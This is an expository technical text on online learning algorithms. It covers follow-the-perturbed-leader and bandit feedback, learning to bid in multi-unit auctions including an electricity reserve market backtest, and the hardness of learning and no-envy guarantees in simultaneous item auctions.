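With ten components, an exact solver, β = 1 and 10 million rounds, the learner explores in about 12% of rounds, and its regret is at most about 3.25 million. With 100 components, the bound falls below the largest possible total only after 343 million rounds. The bound also applies only to oblivious opponents.

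### Why a solver alone is not enough

A learner can build a spanner with an exact solver that accepts any vector, including those with negative entries. The learner has to do this only once, and it takes on the order of n² log n solver calls according to *Follow the Perturbed Leader for Linear Bandits*. Many solvers accept only permitted cost vectors, and Kakade and colleagues prove that such a solver may not be enough to build a spanner.

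Their example has two actions, A = (½, 0, …, 0) and B = (1, −u), where u is a random unit vector that the learner doesn't know. The cost vector is (1, u) in every round, so A costs ½ and B costs 1 − u · u = 0. The learner can play B only if the solver returns it.

Playing A always gives a loss of ½, so the learner learns nothing about u from it. The learner can give the solver vectors of the form (1, v), where v has length at most 1, and the solver will return A unless u · v is at least ½. In high dimensions, two unrelated directions are almost always nearly perpendicular, so each guess succeeds with probability at most about e^(−0.1n). With n = 200, a million solver calls find B with probability at most about 0.2%. If none of them finds B, the learner's regret is T/2, and its α-regret is also T/2 for every α because B has zero loss.

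With full feedback, the learner would see (1, u) after the first round, give it to the solver and get B immediately. The difficulty under bandit feedback is finding actions worth testing. For many practical problems, people can write down a spanner by hand, as with the vendors. For delivery tours, Kakade and colleagues start with one tour that uses every road, then make each test tour by adding two extra trips along a different road.

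### Reaching √T from totals alone

The methods below have regret of order √T when each round's total lies between −1 and 1. The table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors.

| Method | What the learner needs | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| SCRiBLe | A barrier function for the hull, with its first and second derivatives | n^(3/2) · √T |
| Continuous exponential weights | A test of whether a point is in the hull, and random sampling from the hull | n√T |
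| FPL with adaptive noise | An exact solver and a spanner | n^(5/4) · √T |
| FPL with adaptive noise | An exact solver and an optimal design | n√T |

The rate n√T is the best possible in general, up to logarithmic factors. *Self-Concordant Perturbations for Linear Bandits* (Lévy, Valeau and colleagues, 2025) attributes the matching lower bound to a 2007 paper by Dani and colleagues.

The first two methods are hard to use. One needs a barrier function suited to the action set, which is a smooth function that rises to infinity at the edge of the hull. The other, continuous exponential weights, runs in polynomial time, but with such high powers of n and T that *Follow the Perturbed Leader for Linear Bandits* calls it generally impractical. On a combinatorial action set, the learner must also write points of the hull as mixtures of actions.

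Lévy and colleagues achieve √T regret with FPL on two simple action sets, the ball and the hypercube. In the hypercube, each component is a separate choice between −1 and 1. With ten components and 10 million rounds, their regret bound is about 147,000.

*Follow the Perturbed Leader for Linear Bandits* extends the √T rate to general action sets by changing the noise as play goes on. In its simplest version, the noise in each round is normal, with covariance

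λI + Σ ĉĉᵀ,

where I is the identity matrix, λ is a positive constant and the sum is over all past estimates of the cost vector. The estimates are largest in directions where the learner's actions vary little, so the noise grows fastest when the competing actions are close together. The paper proves that no fixed noise distribution satisfies a key inequality from the usual analysis on every action set. This doesn't prove that fixed noise must have high regret, but it explains why the usual proof fails.

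An optimal design is a way of choosing test actions at random that spreads them as widely as possible in all directions. Finding one is NP-hard in general, though convenient designs exist for m-sets and for assignments of workers to tasks. Without one, the learner can use a spanner, which adds a factor of n^(1/4) to the regret. FPL needs more computation here than with full feedback, because the learner has to draw many extra actions in each round to estimate the costs.

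All of these methods have much higher regret when the learner sees only totals. In the ten-stage network, the total delay on a trip can be as high as 10, so the general rate n√T corresponds to a regret of about a million over a million trips. This falls to about 31,600 if the driver also sees the delay on each road taken. A learner that can record separate losses for the components it chose should therefore do so, even if it learns nothing about the others.

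## Bidding for several identical units

When the units on sale are identical, we can treat each vector of bids as a path through a small network, where each edge carries part of the payoff. The bidder's payoff is not linear in its bids, but it is the sum of the payoffs along the path, just as a driver's travel time is the sum of the times along a route. The methods for choosing routes therefore apply.

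Governments sell bonds and emissions permits in auctions of this kind, and grid operators use them to buy electricity.

### Two ways to set the price

Suppose an auction sells K units. A bidder submits bids b₁ ≥ b₂ ≥ … ≥ b_K, one for each unit it might win, and the K highest bids from all bidders win. The first unit is worth v₁ to the bidder, the second adds v₂, and so on, with v₁ ≥ v₂ ≥ … ≥ v_K. The bidder knows its own values but not its rivals' bids.

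To win at least j units, the bidder's j-th bid must beat a threshold θⱼ, the (K + 1 − j)-th highest rival bid. The thresholds never fall as j rises, because each extra unit requires displacing a rival bid at least as high as the one before.

Under the discriminatory rule, also called pay-as-bid, the bidder pays its own bid for each unit it wins. Under the uniform-price rule, every winner pays the same price per unit, usually the highest losing bid, though some auctions use the lowest winning bid.

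Suppose three units are on sale and a bidder values them at 10, 8 and 5. It bids 8, 6 and 3, and the rivals bid 7, 5 and 2. The winning bids are 8, 7 and 6, so the bidder gets two units worth 18 in total. Under pay-as-bid it pays 8 + 6 = 14 and gains 4. If the price is the lowest winning bid, it pays 6 for each unit and gains 6. If the price is the highest losing bid, it pays 5 for each and gains 8.

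### Bid vectors as paths

With ten units and 101 price levels from 0 to 1, there are about 4.7 × 10¹³ possible bid vectors, far too many to list.

Brânzei, Derakhshan and colleagues (2023), in *Learning and Collusion in Multi-unit Auctions*, represent all the bid vectors with a layered graph. Each unit has a layer, with a node for every price level. Edges lead from each price to the same or a lower price in the next layer, since bids can't increase. A start node leads to every node in the first layer, and every node in the last layer leads to an end node. Each path from start to end is one bid vector. Each pair of neighbouring layers has 5,151 edges between them, and the start and end nodes add 202, so the whole graph has 9 × 5,151 + 202 = 46,561 edges.

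The payoffs are simplest under pay-as-bid. Galgana and Golrezaei (2023), in *Learning in Repeated Multi-Unit Pay-As-Bid Auctions*, write the bidder's payoff as

Σⱼ (vⱼ − bⱼ), summed over the units j with bⱼ > θⱼ.

Each term depends on a single bid, so it can go on that bid's node, or equally on any edge leaving the node.

Uniform pricing is harder because one bid can set the price of every unit. Brânzei and colleagues' solution is to charge the bidder its own bids at first and then refund the difference in steps. The edge from price r in layer j to price s in layer j + 1 has the payoff

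- vⱼ − r if the bidder wins at least j units,
- plus j(r − s) if it wins more than j units,
- plus j(r − p) if it wins exactly j units, where p is the auction price.

When the path reaches layer j, the bidder has been charged r for each of its first j units. If the bidder wins more units, the refund j(r − s) lowers the charge for each of these to s, and the next edge adds another unit at that price. If the bidder wins no more, the refund j(r − p) lowers the charge for each to the actual price p.

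This only works if an edge's payoff doesn't depend on the rest of the path. It doesn't, because the bidder wins at least j units exactly when r > θⱼ and more than j exactly when s > θⱼ₊₁. If it wins exactly j, the highest losing bid is the larger of s and θⱼ, and the lowest winning bid is the smaller of r and θⱼ₊₁. (In the last layer, s is 0 and the lowest winning bid is r.)

In the three-unit example, the thresholds are 2, 5 and 7. If the price is the highest losing bid, the edge from 8 to 6 has a payoff of (10 − 8) + 1 × (8 − 6) = 4, and the edge from 6 to 3 has a payoff of (8 − 6) + 2 × (6 − 5) = 4. The path totals match the auction payoffs under all three rules:

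| Rule | Edge 8 → 6 | Edge 6 → 3 | Edge 3 → end | Path total | Value minus payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay-as-bid | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 18 − 14 |
| Uniform, lowest winning bid | 4 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 18 − 12 |
| Uniform, highest losing bid | 4 | 4 | 0 | 8 | 18 − 10 |

To find the best fixed bid vector for the past rounds, the bidder adds up each edge's payoffs over those rounds and finds the path with the highest total. This takes one pass through the graph, so the offline oracle is exact and fast.

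### The learner and the price grid

FPL would work with this oracle, but one pass through the graph can also sum over all paths, so Brânzei and colleagues run Hedge and sample paths without listing them all.

Suppose each of the ten units is worth 1 to the bidder, so each round's payoff is between 0 and 10. Over 10,000 auctions with full feedback, the standard Hedge bound on regret is about 3,970, compared with a maximum possible total payoff of 100,000.

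That bound compares the learner with the best bid vector on the grid. If the auction accepts any price, some vector off the grid may do better. The proof that it can't do much better rounds each of its bids up to the next grid level. The bidder still wins every unit it won before, at a price at most one grid step ε higher. Rounding up may also win extra units, but none of them costs more than ε above its value, provided that the original bids were no higher than the values. (Rounding down would not be safe, because a bid could drop just below its threshold and lose the unit.) The grid therefore adds at most

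KTε

to the regret, which is 1,000 here and brings the total to about 4,970.

A finer grid doesn't necessarily help. With 1,001 price levels, the grid error falls to 100, but the Hedge bound rises to about 5,200 because there are more paths. The total is slightly worse, and the graph has 4.5 million edges. If the auction accepts only whole-cent bids and the grid includes them all, there is no grid error.

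With a step proportional to √(K/T), Brânzei and colleagues get a regret of order K^(3/2) · √(T log T) under either uniform-price rule. For pay-as-bid, Galgana and Golrezaei reduce this to K√(T log T). Since the payoffs are on the nodes, they can keep one probability for each of the 1,010 nodes and in effect run Component Hedge. The probabilities are in the hull if the probability of bidding below any given price does not fall from one unit to the next. The convex optimisation in every round was too slow for their market simulations, so they used exponential weights instead, and the regret still grew only linearly with K in practice.

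No learner can guarantee regret of lower order than K√T under either format. Brânzei and colleagues' proof for uniform pricing uses a choice that large buyers face, between winning every unit at a higher price and winning fewer units at a lower average price. Suppose all ten units are worth 1 to the bidder and the price is the highest losing bid. In each round, a fair coin toss decides whether the rivals bid ⅔ on five units and 0 on the rest, or ⅔ on all ten. A bidder who bids 1 on every unit always wins ten at ⅔ each and gains 10/3. A bidder who bids 1 on five units and 0 on the others wins five, which are free in half of the rounds and sell at ⅔ each in the other half, so the average gain is also 10/3. If the coin is slightly biased, one of these strategies is better, but a bias of order 1/√T is too small to detect reliably in T rounds. A bidder who chooses the wrong strategy loses an amount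 of order K/√T per round, or K√T in total.

### When the bidder sees only its own result

Often the bidder learns only how many units it won and what it paid. The papers call this bandit feedback, but the bidder can use it to compute the payoff of every edge on its own path. The feedback is therefore semi-bandit on the graph, and the bidder can use importance-weighted estimates.

The price grid matters more here, because the learner has to try different prices to learn their payoffs. Brânzei and colleagues' graph has on the order of 1/ε² edges between two layers. Leaving out K and logarithms, the regret from estimating the edges' payoffs is of order √T/ε, and the grid error is Tε. Setting ε = T^(−1/4) balances the two and gives regret of order T^(3/4). With K included, the bound is K^(7/4) · T^(3/4).

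*Improved learning rates in multi-unit uniform price auctions* (Potfer, Baudry and colleagues, 2025) improves this with a different encoding, explained for auctions where the lowest winning bid sets the price. In the three-unit example, the price of 6 was the bidder's own second bid. Any bid vector with a second bid of 6 would have had the same result, so the whole payoff goes to the component "second bid = 6". If the top rival bid were 5.5 instead of 7, the bidder would still win two units, but the rival's 5.5 would be the lowest winning bid. Any vector with a second bid of at least 6 and a third bid of at most 5 would have this result, so the payoff would go to a component for the gap between the second and third bids, at the price step from 5 to 6.

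Ten units and 101 price levels give only 1,910 of these components. Their number is proportional to 1/ε, so the estimation term falls to √(T/ε). Balancing it against Tε gives ε = T^(−1/3) and regret of order T^(2/3), or K^(4/3) · T^(2/3) when the dependence on K is included.

Potfer and colleagues also study an intermediate case, inspired by electricity reserve markets in countries such as France and Germany, in which the auctioneer publishes all the winning bids. A bidder who wins x units then sees the K − x winning rival bids. These are the thresholds for winning more than x units, so the bidder can work out what higher bids would have earned, but not always what lower bids would have earned. This information is enough to achieve regret of order K^(5/2) · √T.

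The table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. The figures in brackets are for ten units and ten million rounds, where the largest possible total is 100 million.

| Format | What the bidder sees | Regret bound | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay-as-bid | All bids | K√T (31,600) | K√T (31,600) |
| Uniform price | All bids | K^(3/2) · √T (100,000) | K√T (31,600) |
| Uniform price | All winning bids | K^(5/2) · √T (1 million) | K√T (31,600) |
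| Pay-as-bid | Its own result | K · T^(2/3) (464,000) | K^(2/3) · T^(2/3) (215,000) |
| Uniform price | Its own result | K^(4/3) · T^(2/3) (1 million) | T^(2/3) (46,400) |

The two bounds of 1 million are equal because they cross at T = K⁷, which is ten million rounds for ten units. Publishing the winning bids improves the guarantee only after that point, although the extra information may be useful much earlier. With constants included, Potfer and colleagues' bound for a bidder who sees only its own result is about 11.7 million.

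Potfer and colleagues proved their T^(2/3) lower bound on regret for auctions where the lowest winning bid sets the price. If the rivals bid the maximum on all units but one, and the bidder wants a single unit, the bidder pays its own bid whenever it wins. This is a first-price auction, so the T^(2/3) lower bound for those auctions applies. The argument fails if the highest losing bid sets the price, because the bidder then faces a second-price auction and can bid its value. Potfer and colleagues therefore left open whether learning is easier under this second rule, which is more common.

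### Is one format easier to learn?

In *Comparing Uniform Price and Discriminatory Multi-Unit Auctions through Regret Minimization*, Potfer and Perchet (2025) answer this question for rivals who don't react. They assume the rivals' bid vectors are independent draws from one fixed distribution, and measure regret against the bid vector with the highest expected payoff. In their uniform-price auction, the price is the highest losing bid.

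With full feedback, the learner's regret is of order K√T in both formats, up to logarithmic factors. Because the rivals' bids are random draws, the learner can simply follow the leader.

With limited feedback, worst-case regret grows as T^(2/3) in both formats. The lower bound for uniform pricing applies if the bidder places some value on a third unit. This bound also settles the question that Potfer and colleagues left open, since random rivals are a special case of arbitrary ones.

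Learning to bid is sometimes easier under uniform pricing, however, because the price can reveal a rival's bid. Under pay-as-bid, the bidder already knows what it will pay for each unit it wins. Under uniform pricing, a bidder that bids 1 on k units and 0 on the rest pays θₖ per unit, so it can measure any threshold directly. Potfer and Perchet's simplest algorithm does this for each k in turn and then commits to the best bid vector. With ten units and ten million rounds, it spends about 215,000 rounds measuring.

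These measurements can be expensive. The bidder sees θₖ only if it lies between the k-th and (k + 1)-th bids. In the hard cases the best vector has two equal bids, and moving them apart to see the threshold between them reduces the payoff in proportion to the gap. In easier cases the bidder gets the information it needs at little cost:

| Situation | Uniform price | Pay-as-bid |
|---|---|---|
| The bidder wants one unit | 0 | T^(2/3) |
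| The bidder wants two units | √T | T^(2/3) |
| Each rival bid, ranked by size, stays in its own separate price band | √T | T^(2/3) |
| Each rival wants one unit, and all draw their bids independently from one distribution | √T | T^(2/3) |

Only the last row assumes that the bids within a round are independent. In that case, the bidder can learn about all the thresholds by seeing one, since they all come from the same distribution.

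A bidder who needs only a few units can reasonably expect to learn faster under uniform pricing, as long as the market is stable. Potfer and Perchet leave open whether this advantage remains when rivals adapt.

### A test on electricity reserves

*Learning to Bid in FCR Markets* applies the encoding with bids and gaps to the European market for frequency containment reserve. Grid operators buy standby capacity by accepting the lowest offers, so providers want to sell at a high price without being undercut. The market covers several countries, and prices can differ between them when transmission limits bind.

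For a provider in a single country, all this reduces to a uniform-price auction. If everyone else's offers are fixed, each unit has a threshold, and the provider sells that unit only if its offer is no higher than the threshold. The number of units in the equivalent auction is the country's own demand plus its transmission capacity. The provider doesn't need to know the demand or offers in other countries, because the thresholds already reflect them.

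The paper's learner is a regularisation-based method for semi-bandit feedback. Its regret is of order log T if the competing offers are random draws from a fixed distribution and √T if they are arbitrary. The √T rate is consistent with the T^(2/3) lower bound because that bound applies to bidders who can name any price, while offers here are in whole cents. The price grid is therefore fixed, and its size is absorbed into the constants of the √T bound. For each update, the learner solves a convex optimisation problem using repeated longest-path computations. This takes less than a minute for up to 500 units, which is fast enough for a daily auction.

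The backtest follows one French provider from July 2020 to May 2024. The market sells six four-hour blocks per day, and the study treats each block as a separate repeated auction with about 1,430 rounds. Each algorithm is run 102 times per block. The baseline is Potfer and colleagues' exponential-weights learner, and both algorithms receive only the price and the quantity they sold as feedback.

The new method had lower regret on the two more stable blocks shown in the paper. From 08:00 to 16:00, however, the baseline's regret varied widely between runs and was often negative, meaning it earned more than the best fixed offer. This can happen when the market shifts during the period, so that no single offer is good throughout. The paper recommends its own method for stable blocks, typically at night, and exponential weights for daytime blocks.

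With ten units and 1,430 rounds, Potfer and colleagues' bound is larger than the largest possible total payoff, so the backtest is more informative than the theory. But the backtest replays historical offers, so competitors never respond to the learner. It also compares the two algorithms only with each other and with the best fixed offer, so it doesn't show whether either would have earned more than an experienced trader.

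## Bidding on different items in simultaneous auctions

When the items on sale differ, a bidder cares about which ones it wins as well as how many. The layered graph for identical units no longer works, because what an item adds to the payoff depends on which others the bidder has won. Representing this in a graph would require a node for every bundle.

The same difficulty arises outside graph problems. Daskalakis and Syrgkanis prove that, in simultaneous second-price auctions, no polynomial-time algorithm can have low regret against every fixed bid vector unless a widely held conjecture about computation is false. They also show that a version of FPL achieves low regret in polynomial time when the bidder is compared with the best fixed bundle of items instead of the best fixed bids.

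### What bundles are worth

A valuation v gives the value of every bundle. The empty bundle is worth nothing, and adding an item never lowers the value. A unit-demand bidder, such as a traveller who needs one hotel room, has a use for only one item, so v(S) is the value of the best item in the bundle S.

XOS valuations are much more general. An additive valuation puts a value on each item and adds these up, and an XOS valuation is the maximum of several additive ones:

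v(S) = max over i of Σ aᵢ(j), summed over the items j in S.

We can think of each aᵢ as one way the bidder could use the items. Suppose a magazine can put one photograph on its cover, where it is worth 4, or run a photo essay, in which each photograph is worth 2, but not both. Then one photograph is worth 4, two are worth 4 in total, and three are worth 6.

A valuation is submodular if an item never adds more to a larger bundle than to a smaller one inside it. Every submodular valuation is XOS, but the magazine's valuation is XOS and not submodular, because the second photograph adds nothing and the third adds 2. A valuation cannot be XOS if it makes items worthless separately but valuable together. Suppose a pair of shoes is worth 10 and each shoe alone is worth nothing. To be XOS, this valuation would need an additive valuation that gives the pair 10, but that would give at least one shoe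 a value of 5 or more on its own.

An additive valuation supports a bundle S if it attains the maximum that defines v(S). Its item values then add up to v(S) on S, and to at most v(T) on any other bundle T. The valuation that supports the bundle of all three photographs assigns a value of 2 to each.

Writing down a valuation for m items may take 2ᵐ numbers, so algorithms usually query it instead. A demand oracle takes a list of prices and returns the bundle with the largest value minus price. If the photographs cost 1, 1 and 3, it returns one of those priced at 1, for a profit of 3. Buying all three would give a profit of only 1. In the posted-price sales of *Improved Combinatorial Auctions with and without Samples* (2026), each buyer receives the bundle a demand oracle would return from the items still available. An XOS oracle takes a bundle and returns an additive valuation that supports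 it. For a submodular valuation, the bidder can find one by adding the bundle's items one at a time and recording how much each increases the value.

### The best fixed bids are hard to find

The hardness theorem covers a simple bidder, who wants only one of m items and values each of them at v. Unless RP contains NP, no learning algorithm that runs in time polynomial in m, v and the number of rounds T can guarantee regret below a polynomial in m and v times T^(1−c), for any c > 0. RP is a class of problems that randomised algorithms can solve in polynomial time, and few researchers expect it to contain all of NP. If it doesn't, the theorem rules out the usual √T regret, as well as weaker guarantees such as T^0.99.

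The proof starts with the offline problem of finding the best fixed bids for a given list of past days. Suppose there are four items and six days. Each item has a threshold of 1 on three of the days and 576 on the others:

- A is cheap on days 1, 2 and 3;
- B is cheap on days 4, 5 and 6;
- C is cheap on days 1, 4 and 5;
- D is cheap on days 2, 3 and 4.

The bidder values any one item at 48. A bid of 2 on an item wins it on days when it is cheap, and a bid above 576 would also win it on days when it costs twelve times its value. The bidder therefore only has to choose which items to bid 2 on.

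| Items with a bid of 2 | Days with at least one win | Total payment | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 141 |
| A and C | 5 | 6 | 234 |
| A and B | 6 | 6 | 282 |
| B, C and D | 6 | 9 | 279 |
| All four | 6 | 12 | 276 |

A day without a win costs the bidder 48, which is more than the total price of all the cheap items over the six days. So the best bids must win something every day. Each item bid on costs 3 over the six days, because all the items are cheap equally often, so the best bids include the fewest items such that at least one is cheap every day. This is the set cover problem, with days in place of tasks and items in place of vendors.

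Daskalakis and Syrgkanis use the same construction for any set cover problem with k days and m items in which every item is cheap on r days. They set v = 2km and the high threshold to k²m². The best total payoff is then

k · v − r · (number of items in the smallest cover),

so anyone who can compute the best payoff also knows the size of the smallest cover, which is NP-hard to find. A good estimate would be enough. One more item in the cover lowers the average payoff by r/k per day, or 0.5 in the example, and Daskalakis and Syrgkanis prove that it is NP-hard to find the best average to within 1/(2k), or about 0.083 here.

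Follow the leader must find the best bids against past days in every round, so even one round of it is intractable for this bidder.

### From a hard history to a hard learning problem

A learner doesn't have to follow the leader, so the proof must also show that any fast low-regret learner could solve the offline problem. For linear costs, giving the learner the same cost vector in every round was enough, but here no single threshold vector can represent the whole list of days.

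Repeating the list of days in the same order doesn't work either. A learner might detect the cycle and bid each day on a single item that will be cheap that day. It would then earn v − 1 per day whatever the size of the smallest cover, so that size couldn't be inferred from its payoff.

Daskalakis and Syrgkanis instead draw each round's thresholds at random from the list. Let u* be the average payoff of the best fixed bids over the list. Over many rounds, those bids earn about u* per round, so a low-regret learner must earn at least about u* too. It also can't earn noticeably more, because it bids before the thresholds are drawn, and no bid has an expected payoff above u*, whatever the learner has seen so far. Azuma's inequality, a standard bound for sums of unpredictable gains, shows that luck averages out over many rounds.

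The learner's average payoff is therefore an estimate of u*. As the learner may itself randomise, they run it T times on the same sequence and average the results. With probability 1 − ζ, the estimate is off by at most

ε + 2km · √(2 ln(2(T + 2)/ζ) / T),

where ε is the learner's regret per round.

In the four-item example, leaving out ε, getting an error below 1/12 with 99% confidence takes about 14.5 million rounds, repeated 14.5 million times. Checking all 16 sets of items directly would be much faster. But the number of rounds grows polynomially with the numbers of days and items, while the number of sets doubles with each new item. A polynomial-time learner with low regret would therefore give a randomised polynomial-time method for set cover, and hence for every problem in NP.

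The argument uses only one fact about auctions, which is that the offline problem is hard to approximate. Daskalakis and Syrgkanis conclude that there is no efficient low-regret learner for any online problem in which one step of follow the leader is hard to approximate in this way.

### How far the theorem reaches

The rivals' bids in this proof are drawn independently from a list that could be published in advance, so assuming that rivals bid randomly rather than adversarially does not help the bidder. The theorem also holds if the bidder must avoid overbidding, meaning that its total bid on any set of items can't exceed the set's value. The same techniques extend to simultaneous first-price auctions.

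Cai and Papadimitriou had already shown that bidding in simultaneous second-price auctions can be intractable when bidders hold beliefs about one another's valuations. Daskalakis and Syrgkanis point out that this hardness comes from beliefs covering exponentially many possible rival bids, whereas here the bidder has a short explicit list and finding the best response is still intractable. Yang and colleagues prove that, for groups of bidders with budgets, polynomial-time algorithms can't keep both every bidder's regret low and its spending within budget, unless randomised algorithms can quickly solve PPAD-hard problems, which include finding Nash equilibria.

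The theorem matters only when there are many items. With five items and eleven permitted bids on each, a computer can run Hedge over all 161,051 bid vectors. The theorem is also a worst-case result, and the past thresholds in a particular market may have a pattern that lets an optimisation program quickly find the best bids against them. If the bidder has an oracle for this offline problem, *Oracle-Efficient Online Learning and Auction Design* (2016) achieves regret of order mK√T for m items by adding invented threshold vectors to the history, when values lie between 0 and 1 and bids are multiples of 1/K. *Adaptive Oracle-Efficient Online Learning* (2022) applies another oracle-based method to the same bidder. The offline problem is therefore the only obstacle, and a bidder without a solver for it needs a different goal.

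### Competing with the best bundle

Daskalakis and Syrgkanis propose no-envy learning. The bidder looks back over all T rounds and asks how much it would have earned by buying one fixed bundle in every round, paying that round's threshold for each item. Its total payoff should satisfy

total payoff ≥ max over S of [T · v(S) − (total of all past thresholds on the items in S)] − (a term that grows more slowly than T).

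No-envy learning is based on Walrasian equilibrium, a set of prices and an allocation in which no buyer would prefer a different bundle at those prices. In the dual of the linear program for allocating items to maximize total value, each bidder's payoff plus the price of any bundle must be at least the bidder's value for that bundle. *Game Efficiency through Linear Programming Duality* (2017) shows that no-envy learning corresponds exactly to this constraint.

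Buying S in every round has the same result as bidding a very high amount on each item in S and 0 on the rest. The new benchmark is therefore the best of these 2ᵐ bid vectors, and low regret against all bid vectors would imply no envy. When m is large, there are still far too many bundles to list, but the problem is easier because the payoff of a fixed bundle is linear in the prices. The bidder can therefore summarise past prices by their total for each item.

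The unit-demand bidder in the hardness theorem doesn't need this, because it never gains from buying a second item. It only has to consider m + 1 bundles, which are the m single items and the empty bundle. With 30 items, it can run Hedge over 31 actions.

### FPL with one invented price vector

For other XOS bidders, Daskalakis and Syrgkanis use the following version of FPL. In round t the bidder

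1. invents a price for each item by drawing it independently from an exponential distribution;
2. adds the invented prices to the past totals and finds the bundle S with the largest value of t · v(S) minus the noisy total price of its items;
3. finds an additive valuation that supports S, bids those values on the items in S, and bids 0 on all others;
4. sees the thresholds of all the items and adds them to the totals, without the invented prices.

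Step 2 takes a single call to the demand oracle. The bidder divides the noisy totals by t, because they cover t − 1 past rounds and one invented round, and asks for the best bundle at the resulting prices.

For example, suppose a bidder values any one item at 10 and has seen three rounds. The price of A was 4, 8 and 3, and the price of B was 6, 5 and 5, so the totals are 15 and 16. Without noise, A leads with 30 − 15 = 15, against 14 for B. Now suppose the invented prices are 4 for A and 1 for B. The scores in round 4 are

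- A: 4 × 10 − (15 + 4) = 21;
- B: 4 × 10 − (16 + 1) = 23;
- both: 4 × 10 − (19 + 17) = 4.

The bidder chooses B, whose supporting value is 10, and so bids 10 on B and 0 on A.

If the threshold for B turns out to be 12, the bid loses and the bidder earns 0. Someone who had ordered B in advance would have paid 12 for an item worth 10. Turning the bundle into bids in this way never does worse than buying it outright. To see why, let a(j) be the supporting values and X the items that the bidder actually wins, which are those in S with a(j) > θⱼ. Then

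payoff ≥ Σ (a(j) − θⱼ) over X ≥ Σ (a(j) − θⱼ) over S = v(S) − Σ θⱼ over S.

The first step holds because X is worth at least the sum of its supporting values. The second holds because every item in S that the bidder lost has a(j) − θⱼ ≤ 0. The bids on any set of items also never add up to more than the bidder's value v for that set, so the bidder never overbids.

### How good the guarantee is

Let P be the highest possible threshold and V the value of all the items together. Daskalakis and Syrgkanis prove that the bidder's total payoff falls short of the best fixed bundle's by at most

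4m√((mP + V)PT) + m(mP + V)(ln T + 1) + V

in expectation. The bidder draws new invented prices each round, so the guarantee also holds against rivals who react to its past bids.

Suppose there are 30 items with thresholds of at most 10, and the whole collection is worth 100. Over 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 882,000, which is nearly the largest possible total of a million. Over a million rounds, it is about 7.8 million out of a possible 100 million. The bound is therefore useful only in auctions that run very often.

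A shorter proof gives a better bound for the same algorithm. The bidder knows its own valuation, so we can treat the t-th copy of v(S) as the current round's value, counted in advance. The bidder then lacks only the current prices, θₜ. As in the earlier proof for FPL, we can compare it with an impossible bidder who also knows θₜ. Knowing θₜ has the same effect as adding θₜ to the invented prices.

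If the invented prices have mean 1/ε, the real bidder chooses any given bundle at least 1 − εmP times as often as the impossible one does. Payoffs span a range of at most mP + V, so not seeing the prices costs at most εmP(mP + V) per round. The noise itself costs the impossible bidder at most m/ε over the whole run, the expected sum of the invented prices. With the best choice of ε, the total is

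2m√((mP + V)PT),

or about 379,000 over 10,000 rounds and 3.8 million over a million.

For 10,000 rounds, the invented prices average about 6,300, while no real price exceeds 10, so the bidder stays out of most auctions at first. If the items' values are additive and one item earns an average profit of 5 per round, the bidder takes about 880 rounds to reach an even chance of bidding on it. This caution is useful when the market is unpredictable, but wasteful if it is stable.

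After each round, the algorithm needs every item's threshold, including for items the bidder lost or didn't bid on, so it suits an auction site that publishes every closing price.

### When the bidder has no demand oracle

For some valuations, finding the best bundle at known prices is itself hard. Suppose an advertiser wants to reach several groups of customers, each worth a certain amount, and every magazine reaches some of the groups. The value of a bundle is the total worth of the groups it reaches. Such valuations, called coverage valuations, are submodular. If each group is worth more than the total price of all the magazines, the best bundle is the cheapest one that reaches every group, so the demand oracle would again have to solve set cover.

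Daskalakis and Syrgkanis give a polynomial-time gradient method for this case. The advertiser keeps a number xⱼ between 0 and 1 for each magazine j. Gradient methods need the expected value to be concave, meaning that the value at a point halfway between two others is at least the average of their values. Buying each magazine j independently with probability xⱼ does not guarantee this. Suppose two magazines reach the same group, which is worth 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) both give a value of 1, but at (½, ½) the advertiser buys neither magazine a quarter of the time, so the expected value is 0.75.

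The advertiser instead buys magazine j with probability 1 − e^(−xⱼ), a rule that Dughmi, Roughgarden and Yan had introduced for designing truthful auctions. A group then has probability

1 − exp(−Σ xⱼ), summed over the magazines that reach it,

of being in the advertiser's reach. This is concave in x. In the example, it is about 0.632 at all three points.

After each round, the advertiser moves x a small step in the direction that would have raised the payoff most, then resets any entry below 0 to 0 and any entry above 1 to 1. The advertiser goes through the chosen magazines in any order and bids on each one the value of the groups it adds to those covered by the earlier ones.

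The price of this method is a weaker guarantee. If xⱼ is 1 for every magazine in S and 0 for the others, the advertiser buys each magazine in S with probability 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. It reaches each of the bundle's groups with at least that probability. The total payoff is therefore at least

max over S of [(1 − 1/e) · T · v(S) − (total of all past thresholds on the items in S)] − 3m(h + P)√T,

where h is the value of the most valuable single item. (The published theorem has √P in place of P, but the proof requires P, since a price vector can have length √m · P.)

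The factor reduces the bundle's value but not its price, so it can greatly reduce the guaranteed profit. A bundle worth 100 at an average price of 40 gives a profit of 60 per round, but the guarantee is only about 23. At an average price of 70, the profit is 30 and the guarantee for that bundle is negative, which is no better than buying nothing. An advertiser with thin profit margins gets little from this theorem, though the method may do better than its guarantee.

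### First-price and all-pay auctions

Under the first-price rule, a bidder who bids its supporting values never makes a profit on them. Daskalakis and Syrgkanis extend no-envy learning to this case with random bids, using an argument from earlier work by Syrgkanis and Tardos. For an item with supporting value a, the bidder can draw its bid b from between 0 and (1 − 1/e)a, with probability density 1/(a − b). Winning with bid b gives a profit of a − b, which cancels the density. If the threshold θ is within that range, the expected profit is the distance from θ to the top of the range,

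(1 − 1/e)a − θ.

If θ is higher, the bidder loses and earns 0, which is at least this much. Adding over the items shows that the bidder does nearly as well as a buyer who pays the thresholds but gets only 63% of each bundle's value.

In an all-pay auction, bidders pay their bids even when they lose. A bid drawn uniformly between 0 and a wins with probability 1 − θ/a and costs a/2 on average, so the expected profit is a/2 − θ. The factor falls from 63% to 50%. In both formats, the bidder chooses its bundle with the same FPL algorithm as before.

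### What the bundle benchmark gives up

A fixed bid wins an item only when its price is low enough, whereas the buyer of a fixed bundle pays whatever its items cost. Suppose the traveller values a hotel room at 100, and the threshold is 60 on five of ten nights and 140 on the rest. Bidding 100 every night wins the room on the five cheap nights, for a total profit of 200. Buying the room every night costs 100 on average, so the profit is 0. A no-envy guarantee therefore does not ensure this traveller any positive profit, even though a bidder in a second-price auction for one room does not need to learn how to bid.

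The gap is just as large in the six-day example from the hardness proof. The best fixed bids earn 282, but each item's average price is 288.5, six times its value, so the best fixed bundle is empty.

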